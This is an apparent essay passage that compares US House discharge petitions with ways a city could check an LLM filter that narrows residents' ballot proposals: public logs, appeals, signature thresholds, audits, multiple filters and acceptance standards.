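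Residents may not be able to describe in advance everything they would accept, since some of the 400 ideas will never have occurred to them. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) studies a decision maker with this problem, such as a regulator who can't conceive of every possible merger. It finds that the best efficient procedure doesn't require the regulator to describe the mergers it would approve, or commit to approving them, in advance.

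Competition between agents can also help. Hajiaghayi and Shin cite work in which several agents each propose an option and only the agent whose option wins gets anything. If the agents draw on similar sets of options, the principal's result approaches what he would get with full information as the number of agents grows. A city could ask several suppliers to screen the same 400 submissions, provided the suppliers didn't all use the same model.

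## Ways to override or check a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper can block a proposal only as long as the people who want a vote can't force one. Krehbiel doubts that a gatekeeper in the House can hold out against a floor majority, while Cox and McCubbins assume that appeals to the floor usually take too much effort to succeed. One such appeal is the discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 of the 435 members sign.

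The two positions make opposite assumptions about how bad forcing a vote is for the median voter. In the worked example with the gatekeeper at 0.4, an override that was as bad for her as a policy loss of 0.5 cut the average outcome from 0.16 to about 0.06. In general, if forcing a vote is as bad for her as a policy loss of c, the average outcome is c²/4 for c below 0.8, so halving c cuts the gatekeeper's effect to a quarter. Once c reaches 0.8, nobody uses the override. Discharge petitions provide some evidence on the size of c.

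### The steps of a discharge petition

A trade association's guide, ASA's *Successful Use of Discharge Petitions* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. A bill sits in committee for at least 30 legislative days, which are roughly the days when the House meets.
2. A member files a petition with the Clerk of the House, and other members sign it.
3. When 218 have signed, the Clerk enters a discharge motion on the House calendar.
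4. After seven more legislative days, any signer can announce that she will offer the motion. The Speaker then has two legislative days to schedule a vote.

If the motion passes, the House can take up the measure. Members increasingly aim the petition at a special rule for the bill instead of the bill itself. Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam* notes that the rule has to wait only seven legislative days, provided the bill has waited 30. The Fulcrum's opinion piece *Why Aren't There More Discharge Petitions?* says members do this because a bill without a special rule is open to unlimited amendments, which opponents can use to wreck it. Signers who discharge a special rule get some positive agenda control, because they set the terms of debate as well as force the vote.

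The wait can be much longer than the rule suggests. In May 2026, Democrats filed a petition for the Major Richard Star Act, which would let more combat-injured veterans collect full retirement pay along with disability benefits. The petition reached 218 signatures on September 15, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026). The House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections, so it didn't pass the bill until November 12.

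Leaders can also resist a discharge petition. According to The Fulcrum, the Speaker can bring up the special rule himself and move to table it, which defeats it without debate. Tabling takes a majority, so it works best before 218 members have signed, or if some signers won't defy their leaders a second time. Leaders can also offer a rival bill, as Republicans did a few weeks after the Star Act petition began. Their package included the Star Act but paid for it by cutting veterans' benefits for tinnitus and sleep apnea.

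Gatekeepers can also try to change the procedure for overriding them. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson briefly floated rules that would make petitions harder to complete. He also "effectively shut down" a petition to let House members with newborn children vote by proxy.

### Why members who lose from blocking seldom sign

In the worked example, a majority-party member at 0.1 would gain 0.5 if the floor moved a policy from 0.7 to 0. She has a strong reason to sign a discharge petition for that bill, but her signature would be public. Members must sign by hand and in person, and the Congressional Record prints their names, as in *Discharge Petitions* (2025). Virginia Foxx, the Republican who chairs the Rules Committee, advised her party's members in the Washington Examiner's *How the once-rare 'discharge petition' is frustrating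 House GOP leadership* (2026): "Nobody should ever sign a discharge petition if you're in the majority." According to The Fulcrum, the risks to a signer include losing her committee seats and facing a primary challenger whom party leaders help to fund.

Leaders also reward loyalty. Jenkins and Monroe found that moderates received extra campaign money in proportion to their policy losses, which suggests that leaders compensate the members most tempted to sign. But the member at 0.1 loses only about 0.2 on the average blocked policy, so a payment that covers her average loss falls well short of the 0.5 at stake on this one. Leaders can still deter her if signing once would end her payments on every other issue too. Petitions are therefore likely to succeed mainly on bills that a few moderates care about a great deal.

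Members of Congress can find it much harder to sign a petition for a bill than to vote for it. One bill in late 2026 would let victims, state attorneys general and members of Congress sue over files that the Justice Department had withheld about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Only four Republicans signed the petition for it, but 208 voted for the bill, which passed 419 to 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Epstein Files Bill Passes 419-4 as Four Republicans Explain Their Opposition*.

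The other was the Star Act. Five Republicans signed, and the House then adopted the special rule by 271 to 135, according to UA.News' *US House approves bill on payments to wounded veterans*, citing Defense News. ABC15's *Major Richard Star Act passes House; Arizona lawmakers divided on veterans benefits* reports that the bill itself passed by 392 to 18. At least 121 members therefore voted for a bill that they had not voted to bring up.

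The final votes probably overstate how many members wanted these bills. A member who votes against a popular bill that is certain to pass angers voters and changes nothing. The signatures greatly understate support, because only members willing to oppose their leaders openly will sign.

Signing a petition is also easier for members who have nothing left to lose politically. CBS News' *House to vote on compelling Justice Department to release more Epstein files* reports that all four Republican signers of the Epstein petition were leaving the House. Thomas Massie, who started it, had already lost his primary to a challenger backed by President Trump. His defeat may discourage other members from signing petitions, but he had opposed Trump on so many matters that the petition alone can't explain it.

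### The 119th Congress as a test

For most of the petition's history, the record supported Cox and McCubbins. The House adopted only 26 of the 563 petitions that members filed between 1931 and 2002, according to a Congressional Research Service count that Wolfensberger cites in The Hill. It took up another 42 by other means, which suggests that leaders sometimes gave way before they lost. Exiled Policy counts two successful petitions from 2001 to 2022. Two more reached 218 signatures in 2024, and both bills became law.

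The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, broke the record for petitions reaching 218 signatures. The June 2026 figures come from the Washington Examiner. The December figures also include the Star Act and the second Epstein bill.

| Stage | Mid-June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions with 218 signatures | 8 | At least 10 |
| Measures that passed the House | 6 | At least 8 |
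| Measures that became law | 1 | 1 known, with another awaiting Trump's decision |

The total of ten is a sum, but ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) still put the number of successes at eight in November, perhaps because it used an older count or a narrower definition. Manríquez (2026) reported in *Scoop* that a petition for a bill to protect some undocumented immigrants from deportation was one signature short in early September, so the total could also be higher than ten.

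Only the first Epstein Files Transparency Act is known to have become law. Trump signed it in November 2025 after dropping his opposition. Johnson brought up the second Epstein bill himself under suspension of the rules, so the House never had to vote on a discharge motion. The Senate passed the second bill unanimously on December 2, but KIOS's *Second Epstein transparency bill heads to Trump after a unanimous Senate vote* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Trump would sign it.

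Most of the other bills went no further than the House. The Senate has no equivalent of the discharge petition, and the president can veto whatever both chambers pass. These overrides have so far done little to change the law, but Johnson has repeatedly lost control of what the House votes on.

### A thin majority or a weak Speaker

Johnson attributes the petitions to his "razor-thin" majority and denies that they challenge his leadership (Gringlas, *A once rare legislative tool is causing headaches for Mike Johnson*). If every member of the minority signs, the number of signers a petition needs from the majority is the majority's seat count minus 217. That is 24 members in a majority of 241, about what Boehner had after the 2010 election, but only three in a majority of 220, which Republicans won in 2024.

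A thin majority also makes it harder for leaders to secure loyalty with favors. Suppose 20 members of the majority would gain from a petition. With 241 seats, leaders can let all 20 sign and still defeat it. With 220 seats, they can lose only two, so they have to satisfy the other 18.

Mike Ricci, a former aide to Boehner and his successor Paul Ryan, told Gringlas that petitions are a referendum on the Speaker when members don't trust him. Earlier Congresses give his explanation some support. Democrats won just 222 seats in 2020, so five defectors would have been enough for a petition to succeed, but by Exiled Policy's count none did in the next two years. Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution told Gringlas that the last Congress with as much success as this one sat about 90 years ago. Democrats then held about three-quarters of the House.

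A thin majority therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a petition to succeed, although it clearly helps. With only a few Congresses to compare, we can't separate the effect of a Speaker from that of the issues he faces. Shor and Kistner's finding that Republican state majorities get rolled more often than Democratic ones also suggests a difference between the parties that is unrelated to Johnson. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and the number of petitions that succeed against them will provide another comparison.

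Events in the 119th Congress weaken cartel theory, but it is still useful. Cox and McCubbins assumed that appeals typically take too much effort to matter, yet that effort fell quickly while the formal rules stayed the same. However, Cox and McCubbins also said that a party needs its members' loyalty on key procedural votes. Signing a petition breaks that loyalty, so the cartel failed where they said it was vulnerable. Moderates still rarely win by petition on issues that fewer people care about.

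The petitions show another weakness in roll rates. Johnson lost control over the Star Act and the second Epstein bill, but most Republicans who voted on them voted yes, so neither vote counts as a roll. A researcher who looked only at final passage would see that the majority party supported both bills but miss that its leaders had kept them from the floor.

### A public log and a right of appeal

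Most checks on the AI filter depend on a public log of rejections, because the city's residents can't organize anything like a discharge petition without a record of what the filter blocked. For each of the 380 rejected proposals, the log would give the text, the date, the filter's score and a reason. Each author of a rejected proposal could check that it appears in the log, and anyone could check that the proposals in the log and on the ballot add up to 400.

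Reading the whole log at three minutes a proposal would take 19 hours. Few residents would do that, but one journalist or campaign group might be enough to spot a pattern. Someone has to remove private details and abusive text before the log is published, which makes that person a second, lesser gatekeeper. Proposal authors can also study the reasons and learn to write what the filter is more likely to accept. An LLM's reason for a rejection may not explain much, because it is further generated text that needn't match whatever lowered the score. The proposals and scores are probably better evidence of bias than the reasons.

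A right of appeal lets an author ask a person to review a rejected proposal. The author needs to learn of the rejection in time to appeal, and the reviewer should judge the proposal before seeing the filter's result, to avoid simply confirming it. The city would also have to reserve a few of the 20 places for appeals, or each successful one would push out a proposal that had already passed the filter.

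If a third of the 380 authors appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the reviewer would need about 32 hours. A larger problem is that confident authors and organized groups will appeal more often than people who assume the machine was right. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may also find each rejection defensible and never notice that most of them hurt the same side. The reviewer is also a gatekeeper, but the city can question the reviewer about these decisions.

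### Automatic passage with enough support

The closest equivalent to a discharge petition would put any rejected proposal on the ballot once enough residents had signed for it. The filter could then no longer block popular proposals, and nobody would have to judge whether it had made a mistake. The process would need a way for residents to find rejected proposals, a limit of one signature per person, and a signature threshold.

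The House's experience suggests keeping the signatures private. Residents don't answer to party leaders, but a city employee might hesitate to sign a proposal that her department opposes. The city can check that signers are real residents without publishing their names.

The number of signatures required is harder to get right. Suppose 2,000 residents each read five rejected proposals, chosen at random. Each proposal would get about 26 readers, so if it needed 200 signatures, it would fail even if every reader signed. Only proposals with a campaign behind them would reach that threshold, and the filter's power would shift to whoever can organize a campaign.

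The city could instead require support from 60% of a proposal's readers, or 16 out of 26. But a proposal that only half of all residents like would still pass about 16% of the time by luck, and with hundreds of such proposals, dozens would get through. More readers per proposal would reduce the errors but require more of the reading that the city wanted to avoid. As a compromise, the city could hold a second round and show the proposals that did well with 26 readers to a few hundred more.

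### Random audits

An auditor can draw rejected proposals at random and judge them again. If 5% of a large pile of rejections are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no error is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 proposals that chance is just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Judging 59 proposals at ten minutes each takes about ten hours, which makes an audit one of the quicker checks.

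The auditor first has to define an error, because the filter had to reject 380 proposals and many of them were probably good. She could count a rejection as wrong if the proposal broke no rule and would have got more votes than something on the ballot, but she needs residents' votes as well as her own opinion to establish that. Someone other than the filter's operator also has to draw the sample.

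The city can learn little about bias from a single error. Suppose the filter rejected 190 proposals from each side, wrongly in 10% of cases on one side and 5% on the other. A sample of 59 would contain about three errors from one side and one or two from the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the auditor checked all 380 and found 19 errors on one side and 9 on the other, an unbiased filter would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. To detect a bias of this size, the city would have to combine several years of audits or test the filter on old proposals.

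Audits can also easily miss a few well-chosen deletions. If the filter decided the parks vote by removing a single proposal, a sample of 59 out of 380 has only a 16% chance of including it. An auditor could improve those odds by checking every rejected proposal on subjects where the ballot offers little choice.

### Several filters

The city could run the 400 submissions through three filters instead of one. Suppose each filter wrongly rejects 20% of good proposals. The effect of adding filters depends on how the city combines their decisions and whether they make the same mistakes.

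| How the city uses the filters | Good proposals rejected |
|---|---|
| One filter | 20% |
| Three independent filters, and a proposal must pass all of them | 49% |
| Three independent filters, and a proposal must pass at least one | 0.8% |
| Three filters with a shared flaw, and a proposal must pass at least one | 10% |

In the last row, half of each filter's errors come from a flaw that all three share, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar text. A hundred filters with the same flaw would still reject 10% of good proposals. The city can therefore gain more from one filter that works differently, such as a panel of residents, than from several more LLMs. It can measure how much the filters' errors overlap by running them all on past proposals and counting how often they wrongly reject the same ones. Filters sold under different brand names may still share flaws, because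 suppliers may build on the same underlying model.

Using three filters can lengthen the ballot. If each filter picks 20 proposals and the city accepts them all, residents could face as many as 60. The city could give each filter six or seven places to keep the total at about 20, but then each filter would have to be more selective, and small biases in its scores would matter more. Three suppliers also mean three contracts and more work for whoever checks them.

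### Letting residents add or amend options

If residents can amend what reaches the ballot, the filter loses most of the extra power it gets from a list-only vote. In the worked example with 20 submissions, the average outcome would fall from 0.30 to 0.16, the same as under an ordinary gatekeeper. If residents can also add new proposals, the filter can't block anything, but the city again has a list that nobody has time to read.

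Allowing amendments can backfire if the filter anticipates them. When the status quo is 0.7, such a filter will keep the subject off the ballot, as the ordinary gatekeeper does, instead of letting a proposal at 0.4 through. Software that scores proposals by a fixed pattern wouldn't react this way, though the people who run it might.

Amending also takes a second round of participation, and few of the Polis participants in Gelauff's data came back after their first session. Residents who return to amend proposals may have different views from those who voted the first time. If they alone decide the amendments, policy moves to their median instead of the city's. The city could let the returning residents write the amendments and everyone vote on them, but that needs a third round. On issues with more than one dimension, there may be no version that beats all the others, so the result can depend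 on when the amending stops.

### What an acceptance rule can guarantee

All of these checks come after the filter has made its choice, but the city could also announce a minimum standard beforehand. The Kleinbergs showed in 2018 that such a standard can guarantee a principal at least half of what he would get on average by seeing every option. Their result draws on the prophet inequality, a theorem about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must decide whether to stop.

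Suppose the best submission on a subject is worth B to residents on average. The city will accept any proposal worth at least B/2, and p is the chance that at least one submission qualifies. The filter forwards the qualifying proposal it ranks highest, which may be the one worth least to residents.

1. Whenever something qualifies, residents get at least B/2. On average, this is worth p × B/2 to them.
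2. If only one proposal qualifies, the filter has to forward it, so residents also get whatever it is worth above B/2. For each submission, the chance that none of the others qualifies is at least 1 − p. The amounts by which submissions exceed B/2 add up to at least B/2 on average, so this is worth at least (1 − p) × B/2.
3. Adding the two gives B/2.

No minimum standard can guarantee residents more than half of what they would get, on average, if they saw every proposal. Suppose one proposal is always worth 1 to residents, and another is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Residents who saw both would get 1.99 on average. If the city accepts proposals worth 1, the filter can always forward just the safe one, and residents get 1. If the city demands more than 1, residents get 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, which also averages 1.

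Residents can do much better when values are less extreme. Suppose a subject attracts 20 submissions, each equally likely to be worth any value from 0 to 1. The best is worth 0.95 on average. With no standard, a hostile filter could forward the worst, which is worth about 0.05 on average. If the city requires a value of at least 0.85, residents average 0.86, or 90% of the best proposal's average value, even when the filter always forwards the worst proposal that qualifies. There is a 4% chance that nothing qualifies and the status quo stays.

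The guarantee also requires the submissions' values to be independent of one another, a condition that fails if a budget crisis makes every parks proposal less attractive at once. As with the earlier rules, the city must know roughly how good submissions tend to be and keep to its standard even when no submission meets it, and the filter must prefer an acceptable proposal to none.

The city also has to measure how much residents value each forwarded proposal. If it asks 400 residents about each of 20 proposals, it can estimate support for each one to within about five percentage points, but that takes 8,000 responses. Support is only a rough measure of value, since residents who back a proposal may care about it a little or a lot.

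### Making people choose between proposing and voting

*Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025) describes a procedure meant to limit agenda setters without a gatekeeper. Each member of a group may either propose or vote, but not both. If only one person proposes, her proposal takes effect without a vote. If two or more do, a random draw picks two of their proposals, and the people who chose to vote decide between them. If nobody proposes, the procedure picks one member's ideal point at random.

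With an odd number of people on a single line, where anyone who proposes gives up their vote, it is an equilibrium for the median voter alone to propose, and she proposes her own ideal point. If five residents want to spend $2, $5, $6, $8 and $9 million on parks, the resident at $6 million proposes that amount. If the resident at $9 million also makes a proposal, the other three vote, and $6 million still wins with the support of those at $2 and $5 million, so she has given up her vote without changing the outcome. If she had been the only one to propose, the median resident would have had a reason to make a proposal too, because it would have won.

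The procedure is less reliable when the number of people is even. Gersbach gives an example with four people at −4, −3, 3 and 4. The two at the ends propose their own ideal points, and the two moderates vote. The vote is a tie, so a coin flip picks either −4 or 4. Neither moderate gains by making a proposal, because her side would then lose her vote.

Gersbach's solution is an artificial agent, a machine that casts one extra vote when the number of people is even and never makes a proposal. He combines it with a longer procedure, in which the winner of each vote faces another proposal until only one is left. Under some technical assumptions, only the median agent then makes a proposal in the unique equilibrium. The machine's ideal point can affect who the median agent is. In the four-person example, the median is the person at 3 if the machine's ideal point is 3.5, and the person at −3 if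 it is −3.5.

Gersbach knows of no real institution that works like this, and the model assumes a single issue and publicly known preferences. It also assumes that people who expect to gain nothing from proposing will vote instead. In a city of thousands, one vote is so unlikely to matter that people who enjoy seeing their ideas on a ballot would readily give up their vote to make a proposal. If many people made proposals spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the draw picked two, the winner would be, on average, a third of a unit from the median. The longer procedure would find the best of the 400 submissions, but residents would have to read all of them and vote 399 times.
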